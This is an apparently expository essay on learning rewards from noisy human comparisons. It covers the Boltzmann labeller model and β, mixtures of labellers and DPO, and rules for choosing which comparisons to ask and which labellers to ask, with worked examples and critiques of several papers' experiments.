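Changing the rewards doesn't solve the problem either. As with randomly flipped answers, the log-odds don't add up as the Boltzmann formula requires. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 2. The pool's log-odds are 1.44 for A over B and 1.86 for B over C, so they should be 3.30 for A over C. They are actually 2.30, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons at any β.

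Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the same kind of loop to prove that a single Boltzmann labeller can't represent every mixture of Boltzmann labellers. They multiply the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, then multiply the probabilities of the opposite choices. The two products are always equal for a single Boltzmann labeller, but they are 0.064 and 0.023 for the mixed pool. The labellers in the proof have different reward functions, but labellers who differ only in β raise the same problem, because changing β has the same effect as rescaling the reward function.

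A single labeller can also fail this test. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a labeller who gives equally little attention to every comparison only shrinks the learned rewards, but if attention varies between comparisons, generally no reward function fits. This is one reason to set β separately for each answer. Passing the test proves little, though, because someone who just favours concise answers or familiar formats can pass it perfectly.

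Mixtures also make the learned ranking depend on how noisy the labellers are. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three options. One group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second option has the highest average. DPO wrongly ranks the first option above the second at β = 1, but ranks them correctly at β = 0.5. With enough data, DPO ranks options by how often they win comparisons. At a high β, an option with a very large reward advantage wins hardly more often than one with a moderate advantage, so the noisier labellers produce the better ranking in this example.

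### What anonymous answers leave out

If a dataset doesn't record who gave each answer, even unlimited data may not show which option has the higher average reward. Suppose β = 1 and people pick A over B 55% of the time overall. If every person picks A 55% of the time, the average reward gap is 0.2 in favour of A. If instead 60% of people pick A about 92% of the time and the other 40% pick it once in a thousand times, the average gap is 1.3 in favour of B. The anonymous data look the same in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank options by average reward from such data.

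Knowing which labeller gave each answer doesn't solve the problem of scale, because strong preferences and careful answering can produce the same data. The 40% might strongly oppose A, or they might prefer B only mildly but answer very carefully.

Knowing which answers came from the same person makes it possible to estimate how much people vary. If random members of the mixed pool each answer a question with a gap of 1 twice, and forget their first answer, they pick the better option both times in 69% of cases. Identical labellers with the same overall accuracy would do so in 65% of cases. Detecting this difference would take roughly 700 pairs of answers. Shirali and colleagues avoid asking the same question twice by training a model on any two answers from the same person, then using it to predict how often repeated answers would match.

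This estimates how much people's preferences vary, and the estimate is used to correct DPO, but it doesn't identify the groups behind the variation. According to a proof cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two options can't reveal the full mix of hidden labeller types, so researchers need rankings of at least three options.

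## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A learner usually has far more pairs of options than labellers have time to compare, so a query selection rule decides which pairs the labeller sees. When the learner chooses its own questions, the assumed β affects both which questions it chooses and how it interprets the answers.

### The main selection rules

Most rules score a batch of candidate pairs and ask about those with the highest scores. They pick greedily, without planning later questions, because finding the best whole sequence takes too much computation. The main rules are:

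- **Random choice.** The learner draws pairs at random, so β has no effect on the choice.
- **Model uncertainty.** The learner asks about pairs whose answers it finds hard to predict. One version uses the entropy of a single reward model's prediction, which peaks at one bit when the model gives each option a 50% chance. Another trains several reward models and measures how much their predictions disagree. In both versions, β determines how far a given reward gap moves a prediction away from 50%.
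- **Coverage.** The learner asks about pairs that differ from one another. Lee and colleagues describe each pair by the states in its two clips, then choose pairs so that every candidate is close to a chosen one. Again, β has no effect on the choice.
- **Volume removal.** Sadigh and colleagues used this rule for robots in 2017. The learner keeps a large sample of possible reward functions, each with a weight. An answer multiplies each weight by the probability that the reward function gave to that answer, which depends on β. The learner asks the question that should remove the most total weight.
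- **Information gain.** The learner asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward function, in bits.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, calculate information gain from the same kind of sample:

1. For each possible reward function, use the Boltzmann formula and the assumed β to predict the labeller's answer.
2. Average the predictions and calculate the entropy of the result. This is the learner's uncertainty about the answer.
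3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction separately, then average these entropies. This is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, because the labeller sometimes errs.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

The learner uses the assumed β to update its beliefs no matter which rule chose the question, so even a learner that asks random questions can reach wrong conclusions if it assumes the wrong β.

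### How β can change the best question

Suppose a learner can ask about one of two pairs. In pair 1, it thinks A and B are equally likely to be better, and the gap between them is 0.5 either way. In pair 2, it is 85% sure that A is better, and the gap is 3 either way.

At β = 0.5, a labeller picks the better option in pair 2 with probability 0.818. The learner therefore expects the answer A with probability

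0.85 × 0.818 + 0.15 × 0.182 = 0.722

The entropy of that prediction is 0.852 bits. The labeller's randomness accounts for 0.685 bits, which leaves an information gain of 0.17 bits. In pair 1 the entropy of the learner's prediction is 1 bit, but the labeller is right only 56% of the time, so their randomness accounts for 0.99 bits and the gain is 0.01 bits. The table gives the results for other values of β.

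| β | Pair 1 (50/50, gap of 0.5) | Pair 2 (85/15, gap of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

A careful labeller's answer can nearly settle pair 1, providing almost a full bit of information. The learner is already 85% sure of the answer to pair 2, so asking about it can never provide more than 0.61 bits. With a careless labeller, though, an answer about pair 1 is close to a coin toss, so it is better to ask about pair 2, where the difference is obvious.

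When β is close to 0, the information gain is approximately β² × (variance of the gap under the learner's beliefs) / 5.5. The variance is 0.25 for pair 1 and 4.59 for pair 2, so pair 2 gives up to 18 times as much information. When the labeller is careless, the learner should look for pairs where the possible reward functions imply very different gaps, even if it can already guess which option is better.

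Volume removal does not capture this reversal because, with two options, it ranks questions in the same order as the entropy of the learner's average prediction, so it ranks pair 1 higher at every positive β. Disagreement does better, because its ranking reverses at a β of about 3.6 if the learner measures it by the variance of the predicted probabilities.

### Choosing with one β and reading with another

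The same two pairs show what happens when β is wrong at only one of the two stages. The next table gives the average change in log₂ of the probability that the learner assigns to the truth. When β is right at both stages, this average change equals the information gain. A negative number means the answer tends to mislead the learner.

| Actual β | Wrong β | Right at both stages | Wrong in choosing | Wrong in reading | Wrong in both |
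|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −7.0 | −2.2 |

Underestimating β wastes information at both stages. If a labeller with β = 10 unexpectedly picks B in pair 2, B is almost certainly better, but a learner that assumes β = 0.5 still gives A a 56% chance of being better.

Using too high a β to choose the question loses most of the information the learner could have gained, but using it to interpret the answer does far more damage. A labeller with β = 0.5 picks the worse option in pair 2 about 18% of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 10 treats such a mistake as practically impossible. The damage is smaller if the learner also uses the wrong β to choose the question, because it then asks about pair 1, where the smaller gap limits how much one answer can change its beliefs.

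These numbers are for a learner that can't rescale its rewards. If it can, and all the answers come from one labeller, a wrong β eventually stops affecting which questions it asks. While the learner has few answers, a wrong β can still lead it to ask poor questions.

### Near-ties

Bıyık and colleagues give an example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. At first, it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the preferred one. Using volume removal, the robot would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, since the answer should rule out half the range. But a person can't see the difference between those speeds, so the robot would learn almost nothing about their preference from the answer.

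Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Each answer to such a question has a probability of 50% under every reward function, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half the total weight, the most that a question with two options can be expected to remove. But the proportions between the weights don't change, so the learner's beliefs stay the same. In practice, volume removal works only because the search for the best question usually stops at some other pair.

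Rules based on the entropy of a single model have a similar weakness. A 50% prediction has an entropy of one bit whether the model hasn't yet learned which option is better or has correctly learned that the two are almost equal. As training goes on, the model learns the order of more pairs, and those that still have high entropy are increasingly the near-ties, on which a Boltzmann-rational labeller makes the most mistakes.

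Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the labeller's uncertainty from the learner's. If two options are almost equal under every plausible reward function, the learner and the labeller are both uncertain and information gain is close to zero. When β is infinite, the labeller never makes mistakes and is uncertain only about exact ties. For every other comparison, information gain then equals the entropy of the average prediction, so choosing questions by entropy in effect assumes such a labeller.

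Bıyık and colleagues simulated four robot tasks, each with 100 different reward functions, and found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. The simulated labeller also gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions than to the volume-removal questions, particularly early on, and slightly fewer than to random questions. Letting the labeller answer "about equal" reduced mistakes further.

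Fifteen people then answered questions chosen by each rule in two simulations, and 12 did so with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had chosen them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. This is good evidence against volume removal, but the study with people didn't include random questions for comparison. The experiments with simulated labellers also don't show how well information gain works when β is wrong, because those labellers followed the same formula that the learner assumed.

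The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if each question carries a penalty, the learner should stop when even the best question's expected information gain is smaller than its penalty. A learner with the wrong β can therefore stop too soon. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.2 bits, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 won't ask about either pair in the example, while one that assumes β = 10 will.

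### When a close comparison is worth asking

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative comparisons to ask. Their learner must correctly order every pair in a fixed set, and it calculates a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap. If the whole interval is above zero, the learner can already order the pair, however wide the interval is, but it needs more answers if the interval includes zero, even a narrow one.

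Zhao and Jun criticise two standard methods from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure. D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the feature weights, and G-optimal design reduces the width of the widest interval. Neither method accounts for whether an interval includes zero. Zhao and Jun divide each interval's width by the size of the gap, which directs more questions to pairs with small gaps.

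Their argument is compatible with Bıyık and colleagues' because two options can be close for different reasons. The learner gains nothing from a comparison of two nearly identical robot movements. But if one restaurant is much cleaner than another and much less spicy, the differences may roughly cancel out, and the person's answer is then useful evidence of how they weigh cleanliness against spiciness. For a given difference in features, the Fisher information is greatest at an exact tie. Such a pair also has high information gain while the learner is uncertain about how the person weighs the two features.

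Whether the order of a close pair is worth learning depends on how the system will use the rewards. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the labeller picks the better option 52.5% of the time. The labeller would have to answer that question about 1,600 times for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero, compared with 20 times for a gap of 1. Pooling pairs that share features reduces the number of answers needed. A robot that needs one good route loses only 0.1 in reward by getting this pair wrong, so the effort is hard to justify. Zhao and Jun, however, want a reward model that can rank all the responses to a prompt, not just find the best one.

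Their theory allows for noisy labellers, but it assumes that the answers follow the chosen probability formula exactly and that no pair is an exact tie.

### Sampling rules on the Quadruped task

Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on Quadruped, a B-Pref task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. They tested random choice, disagreement among three reward models, the entropy of a single model, coverage, and combinations of coverage with each uncertainty rule. Over ten runs, the robot earned the most true reward when comparisons were chosen by disagreement or entropy. Coverage was no better than random choice, and it took longer to run.

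Lee and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty rules were choosing near-ties by counting how often the Equal labeller declared a tie under a budget of 2,000 questions. The uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules, but also to more reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that the uncertain pairs were informative enough to make up for the extra ties.

I would not take this as evidence that near-ties are harmless when labellers make mistakes. When the Equal labeller declares a tie, it gives the learner correct information that the gap between the clips is small. A Boltzmann-rational labeller would pick one almost at random, and the learner would count that choice as evidence that the chosen clip is better.

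The choice of questions may also have affected B-Pref's main results. Lee and colleagues used disagreement sampling for all the learners in that part of the benchmark, so the learners may have performed poorly with the Boltzmann-rational Stoc labeller partly because they asked it harder questions. The selection rule doesn't affect the Mistake labeller's noise rate.

The timing of the questions mattered less than the choice of pairs. With the error-free Oracle labeller, asking more questions early in training rather than late made little difference on most tasks.

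### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

A learner can also choose between comparisons and other kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the information gain of the best available comparison, demonstration and request to stop the robot in their grid of coloured tiles. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high. At low β, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations, even though the simulated person was equally rational in both and a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths instead of just two.

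Ghosal and colleagues explain the result with a small artificial example. Most of the choices available to a demonstrator reveal little about the reward function, and a nearly random demonstrator usually makes one of these uninformative choices. A comparison can exclude them and offer two options that strongly distinguish one reward function from another. But the learner may ask about something irrelevant to the person, who then has no preference between the options. In the example, comparisons are better when β is below about 1, and demonstrations are better above that.

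The same authors tested the two roles of β separately. They ran four versions of the learner, using either the actual values or a default when choosing the feedback, and either set of values when interpreting it. The results depended on which kind of feedback was most reliable:

| Actual β (demonstrations, comparisons, stops) | Default β | Where the right β mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10, 1 | 1 | Choosing the feedback |
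| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting it |

In the first case, a learner that chooses its questions using the actual β values asks for comparisons. Interpreting the answers at β = 1 instead of 10 is then a fairly harmless underestimate. But a learner that chooses using the default doesn't account for comparisons being far more reliable, and may waste questions on nearly random demonstrations. In the second case, the learner mostly asks for demonstrations even with the default, which is a reasonable choice. The harm comes from interpreting them as ten times as rational as they are. In a third test, where the default is too high for every kind of feedback and comparisons are the most reliable, the right β matters both for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers.

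In the first case, underestimating how well someone compares paths contributed to the poor choice, which qualifies the advice to guess low. But the default was also ten times too high for demonstrations, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of underestimation. The information-gain results suggest that underestimation alone can lead to a poor choice. If someone is very rational in both kinds of feedback, a learner that assumes a low β for both will ask for comparisons when demonstrations would teach it more.

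The assumed β can even differ between features within one question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that have learned from demonstrations in which the person neglected some features, such as how close a coffee cup came to someone. The robot discards what it learned about the neglected features, then chooses comparisons by information gain. In simulations, this beat ordinary information gain by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. Both methods chose comparisons by information gain, so the improvement came from starting with better beliefs.

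The robot can also tell the person which neglected feature to focus on. It then sets β to 0 for all other features, so it treats the answer as evidence about the neglected feature only. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations improved the learned rewards.

Setting β to 0 is a strong assumption about how people follow instructions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all of them. If someone keeps weighing the other features, the robot will wrongly attribute their choice to the one it named. Even if people follow the instruction perfectly, their answers don't show how to trade the neglected feature off against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined.

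### Active selection for language models

Recent experiments with language models give mixed results and provide little evidence about noisy labellers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers during training and a program labels pairs of them. The active rule first picks prompts for which the model's answers have high entropy, then picks the answer pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

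Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, this rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The rule did help the fragile Gemma-2B model. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one labeller and 12 with another, mainly because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

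None of the experiments tested the rule at a chosen noise rate. In the GPT-5 experiments, models from the same family both labelled the pairs and judged the results. In such a test, learning a labeller's consistent bias can appear as an improvement.

In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) obtained better results on mathematics and science problems. They ran four rounds of training, each with 300 labels from GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at the end.

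| Model and test | Random | Entropy | Least certain pairs | Both rules | COACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

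The three simple active rules usually beat random choice, by a wide margin on WebInstruct, but all three did worse than random choice when Qwen3-4B trained on MATH. COACT scored highest every time, partly because it also trains on pairs that the model labels itself and on new problems that the model writes. When Xu and colleagues removed both additions in the Llama3-8B experiments, COACT scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct, so its selection rule alone clearly beat random choice only on WebInstruct.

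GPT-5 had the correct answers while it labelled these pairs, so its labels should have been nearly error-free. Xu and colleagues found that COACT did about as well when GPT-5 relied on its own judgement. But GPT-5 is rarely wrong on school mathematics, so this result is little evidence of how well the selection rules would work with a careless labeller.

The two papers also test different ideas under similar names. Both cite Muldrew and colleagues' 2024 work on active preference learning, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* picks pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, while one of the rules in *COACT* picks pairs whose order the model is least sure of. A Boltzmann-rational labeller would probably make fewer mistakes under the large-difference rule, provided the predictions are roughly right, and more under the least-certain rule. This drawback of the least-certain rule is hard to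 see in experiments where the labels are nearly error-free.

A direct test would run each selection rule and random selection with the same simulated labeller at several values of β, then score the trained models against the gold reward model.

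## Choosing which labeller to ask

Once the learner has a question, it may also be able to choose who answers it. The methods in this section assume that all labellers share one reward function but differ in β, and sometimes in what they charge.

A less rational labeller is sometimes better value. Suppose a crowd worker with β = 1 charges 1 unit per answer and an expert with β = 2 charges 3. For a gap of 1, the expert's answer has a Fisher information of 0.42, while three independent answers from crowd workers cost the same and provide 0.59. For a gap of 0.1, the expert provides 0.99 and the three crowd workers only 0.75. The learner should therefore save the expert for close comparisons, but it can't identify them in advance.

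### Picking the most useful labeller

Barnett and colleagues use the learner's current beliefs to estimate how much each labeller's answer would help. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw two options at random.
2. For each labeller, work out how likely each of the two possible answers is, and what the learner would believe after hearing it.
3. Calculate the error of those updated beliefs. The learner doesn't know the true weights, so it averages the error over all the weights it considers possible.
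4. Ask the labeller with the lowest expected error, and update the beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat until the entropy of the beliefs falls below a chosen threshold.

The choice of labeller depends on how the learner measures error. Barnett and colleagues test two measures, squared error and log loss. Squared error is the average squared distance between the true weights and weights drawn from the learner's beliefs. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true weights. Minimising expected log loss is the same as maximising information gain.

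Suppose the learner thinks the gap between A and B is −0.1 with probability 10%, 0.1 with probability 45%, and 3 with probability 45%. The table compares three labellers and shows the expected share of the learner's total weight that each answer would remove under volume removal.

| Labeller | Expected squared error | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (β = 0) | 4.27 | 1.37 | 50% |
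| β = 1 | 3.29 | 1.18 | 41% |
| No mistakes | 3.78 | 0.90 | 18% |

The error-free labeller is the better choice under log loss, because their answer settles which option is better and so removes the most uncertainty in bits. But if they pick A, the learner still can't tell a gap of 0.1 from a gap of 3. The labeller with β = 1 picks B 48% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 5% of the time if it is 3, so their answer helps to separate the two possibilities that are furthest apart. This makes them the better choice under squared error.

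Volume removal favours the labeller who answers at random, just as it favours questions with two identical options. Barnett and colleagues also reject volume removal for choosing labellers, but they say it favours high β. Their claim holds for a simpler update, in which reward functions that agree with the answer keep their full weight and only the others shrink. Neither version of volume removal measures how accurate the learner's beliefs become.

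### The restaurant experiment

Barnett and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and a yes or no for vegan-friendliness. The learner had to find the weight of each feature, which could be anything from −10 to 10. It could ask any of 21 labellers, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Each trial had 100 questions. The researchers repeated the trial 100 times with new true weights, and gave every method the same pairs of restaurants.

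Choosing labellers by either error measure beat always asking the most rational one, asking one at random, and always asking the one with β = 1. Choosing by a given measure gave the best results on that measure. The most useful β fell during training, as the learner went from learning which restaurants were better to learning by how much.

The large rewards in this experiment made highly rational labellers look less useful than they might be elsewhere. With weights and features on these scales, the rewards of two random restaurants typically differ by about 30. Even the labeller with β = 0.2 would misjudge a gap that large only once in 400 answers, and the one with β = 4 would almost never make a mistake except on near-ties.

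Real labellers of chatbot answers make far more mistakes. Answers are most informative about size when the labeller is right 92% of the time. If every available labeller is right less often than that, the most rational one is the best to ask about both order and size, ignoring cost. The agreement figures for chatbot and summary comparisons suggest that this is usually the case, so I expect "ask the most rational labeller" to be a better rule there than it was in the restaurant experiment.

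### Deciding when to ask

The restaurant learner only asks questions, but a deployed system also has to do its job, and every question takes time or money away from that. Freedman and colleagues model this trade-off as a "hidden utility bandit". At each step, the system either chooses an action, which produces an item whose reward it can't see, or pays a labeller to compare two random items. It tries to maximise total reward minus the cost of asking, with later steps counting for less.

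Their main example is a program that recommends AI conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference publishes 80% applications and 20% theory, so its average paper is worth 6.6. A second publishes 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better recommendation. The order of the three paper types is the same in both cases, so the program must also learn how much more the student values one type than another.

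Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, plans several steps ahead. It keeps a probability distribution over how much each type of paper is worth and what each conference publishes. Before each step, it simulates many possible sequences of recommendations and questions, using rewards and conferences drawn from that distribution. At the end of each simulated sequence, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming it will keep recommending whichever conference then looks best. It takes the first step with the highest average total reward. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm looks only one answer ahead and ignores costs.

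The researchers tested the planner on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It could ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The professors charged nothing, but each question used a day on which the student could have read a paper. The planner earned more discounted reward than the baselines, which either acted at random or followed a fixed schedule. The scheduled baselines mixed questions and recommendations for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then always recommended the conference that looked best.

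This scoring heavily penalizes early questions. With the paper's reported discount of 0.99, the first 200 steps carry 87% of the total weight, and the longest baseline asks questions during about half of them. The two longer baselines found the best conference about as often as the planner did, but collected less reward along the way.

The choice of professor also makes the comparison uneven. According to the paper, the scheduled baselines used only the professor with β = 0.01, who is right 51.7% of the time even when comparing an application paper with a theory paper. About 33 answers on that pair would put the two types in the right order only 58% of the time. Baselines relying on this professor seem unlikely to find the best conference as often as the paper reports.

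A fairer test of choosing labellers compares the planner with a version that can decide when to ask but gets a random professor each time. This version earned less and recommended all the conferences about equally often. The choice was easy, though, because one professor was almost infallible and the other two were nearly or completely random. The experiment shows the value of avoiding useless labellers, but it gives little evidence about learning from mistakes. The professor with β = 0.01 would have to answer about 40,000 questions to show whether applications beat benchmarks by 3 or by 1.

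In an appendix, Freedman and colleagues gave the professors costs of 1, 2 and 3 and then scaled those costs up. As the costs rose, the planner asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less.

The paper also gives a formula for the maximum number of questions needed, but the formula can't be right. For ten correct answers from a labeller who is right 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, it gives a maximum of 1.2 questions. This maximum also falls as the required confidence rises, when it should increase.

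### Vaccines and the price of a test

Freedman and colleagues' second application is a simulated vaccine trial, with their three COVID-19 tests as the labellers. At each step, the program either pays for a test or gives a patient vaccine A, vaccine B or no vaccine. The average rewards are 7.5 for vaccine A, 5.75 for B and 5 for no vaccine.

The researchers estimated that a symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62. They write that they multiplied these prices by 0.05, but the costs in their table are 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, which implies a multiplier of 0.005. At 0.05, a PCR test would cost 3.1, a substantial part of the reward for treating a patient.

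The test prices in the table are small compared with the reward lost by running a test. Each test takes up a step that would have earned about 6.1 on average even if the program had picked the treatment at random. The planner found the best vaccine with few tests, but a program that picked treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this program did well by avoiding high testing costs. Nearly all of those costs must come from the lost steps.

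Identifying vaccine A adds about 1.4 reward per step compared with random treatment, so it takes four or five steps to recover the reward lost to one test. Over a long trial, a good planner should be able to gain more from testing than it loses. The result may reflect the difficulty of planning, since this problem has five times as many possible states as the conference problem and the planner only approximates the best strategy.

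### Labellers who know different subjects

A single β per person is too simple when people have specialities. A doctor may judge medical answers carefully but code poorly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make β depend on the comparison as well as the labeller. Each of their four simulated labellers has a speciality, a region of robot behaviour in which β is at most 1. Outside that region, β falls towards 0 along a bell curve.

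They used PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from preferences, to train one simulated robot to balance a pole on a cart and another to walk on two legs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward across five runs.

| Who answers | Which clips | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeller | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the question | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
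| Highest β for the question | Similar to each other | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β for the question | Both rules combined | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the specialist more than tripled the reward for walking. The improvement in pole balancing was also large, but the five runs varied so much that it could be due to chance.

Specialities also affect which questions are worth asking. If the two clips in a pair fall within different labellers' specialities, perhaps no labeller can compare them reliably. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by choosing similar clips. This risks pairs that are too alike to teach the learner anything, so they also tried balancing similarity against disagreement between the reward models. The three rules' results are too close to tell apart with five runs.

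The experiment gave the selection rule each labeller's exact β for each question, which the paper acknowledges wouldn't be possible with people. The results therefore estimate how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help.

### Choosing the question and the labeller together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the labeller in one step. Each labeller has a separate β for each topic, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method uses D-optimal design, so it picks the combination that most reduces the volume of the confidence region around the weights. This is equivalent to choosing the question and labeller with the highest value of

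β²p(1−p) × variance of the learner's current estimate of the gap

The first part is the Fisher information from one answer, with p calculated from the current estimate of the gap. The second is large when the estimated weights are uncertain for the features that differ between the two options. After each answer, the learner refits the weights and recalculates every score.

The best labeller can change from one question to the next. A labeller with β = 0.8 scores five times as high as one with β = 2 when the estimated gap is 3, but only a fifth as high when the gap is 0.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to compare legal answers, because less expert people can also be informative. I think this goes too far, because the mathematics applies to people whose mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Someone without legal training may confidently prefer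 a persuasive answer that is completely wrong.

In the main simulation, 20 labellers had β values between 0 and 2 on each of five topics, and the learner chose 1,000 questions from 10,000. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights.

| What the learner chose | Error |
|---|---|
| Neither (both random) | 3.30 |
| Labeller only | 2.16 |
| Question only | 1.48 |
| Both | 1.25 |

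Choosing questions helped more than choosing labellers, and doing both helped most. But the true weights have a length of 1.12, so a learner that set every weight to zero would have had a lower error than any of these methods. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well any of them works.

A robustness test added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the β values used for selection, and the results stayed stable. However, all the errors were overestimates and, according to the paper, they affected only the selection step. Overestimating β when interpreting an answer usually does much more damage.

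The same paper comes closest to testing labeller selection on a language model. Liu and colleagues used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, dividing the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They used Gemma-7B, a small open model, to turn each answer into 3,072 features, then learned a weight for each feature from 5,000 selected comparisons, without retraining Gemma.

To test the resulting reward models, they had each one choose among the two to four answers that people had already scored for each prompt. When the learner selected comparisons in batches of 50, the chosen answers had these average human scores out of 100:

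| What the learner chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 68.4 |
| Neither (both random) | 68.7 |
| Labeller only | 69.3 |
| Both | 69.7 |

This time, choosing the labeller helped more than choosing the question, whereas in the simulation it helped less. Choosing both beat choosing neither by only 1 point, and by 0.5 points with batches of 100. The improvement was sometimes larger on other tests. For example, accuracy on the easy AlpacaEval comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark rose from 79% to 91%.

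The PRISM experiment has two weaknesses as a test of labeller selection. Each person in PRISM rated answers to their own prompts, so the data can't show how someone from another group would have answered the same question. The researchers also assumed that every group had β = 1 on the first topic when fitting the β values. They needed this assumption for only one group to fix the scale. Making it for all 14 rules out any difference in reliability between groups on that topic and can distort the estimates for the other 21 topics.

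### A test with real crowd workers

Simulated labellers follow whatever formula the researchers choose, so labeller selection is worth checking with real people. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, where workers sorted texts into categories. This task has no reward gaps and doesn't use the Boltzmann formula, but it also involves choosing whom to ask.

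For each of three datasets, nine or ten hired workers all labelled the same 3,000 texts. Their average accuracy was 74% on news articles, 79% on consumer complaints and 57% on film plots. Accuracy varied widely between workers, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points on the film plots. More accurate workers cost more, at prices from 1 to 10, and each method had a budget of 100 per round for ten rounds.

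Four of the eight methods chose only the texts and sent them to random workers. Two chose a single best worker for each text, and two could ask several workers about the same text. No method was best on all three datasets. Methods that could ask several workers tended to beat those that chose one. ImpOr, which chose a single worker, was among the best on news and the worst on film plots.

Totakura and colleagues suggest that a few clean labels can be better than many noisy ones, but the results on film plots only partly fit this explanation. The winning method bought about four labelled texts per round, of which three were correct, while ImpOr bought 28, of which only 13 were correct. But CEAL, the other single-worker method, did significantly worse than the winner even though it had more correct labels and a higher accuracy, with 14 correct out of 17 per round. With only three runs per method,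 I would treat the ranking as tentative.

Asking more people can't correct a mistake they all make. For 89 of the 3,000 news articles, no worker chose the official category. Nine of the ten workers put one of these articles, about currency traders, under business, but its official label was world news. The workers' answer seems at least as reasonable, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the official labels.

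The researchers also replaced the workers with ten machine-learning models, as earlier studies had done. On news articles, the performance of most methods then stayed flat or got worse as they collected labels. This is a reason to be cautious about simulated labellers, but the models had been trained on the same 500 texts as the system they were labelling for, so their labels gave it little new information.

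### Finding out whom to trust

Most of these methods assume that the learner already knows each labeller's β, but estimating β can take more answers than the selection saves. In the restaurant experiment, estimating β to within 10% would take 230 calibration answers from each of the 21 labellers, or about 4,800 in total, compared with the 100 questions the learner then asked. Rough estimates need fewer answers and may be enough to avoid the worst labellers. The extra answers also matter less if the same people work on many projects.

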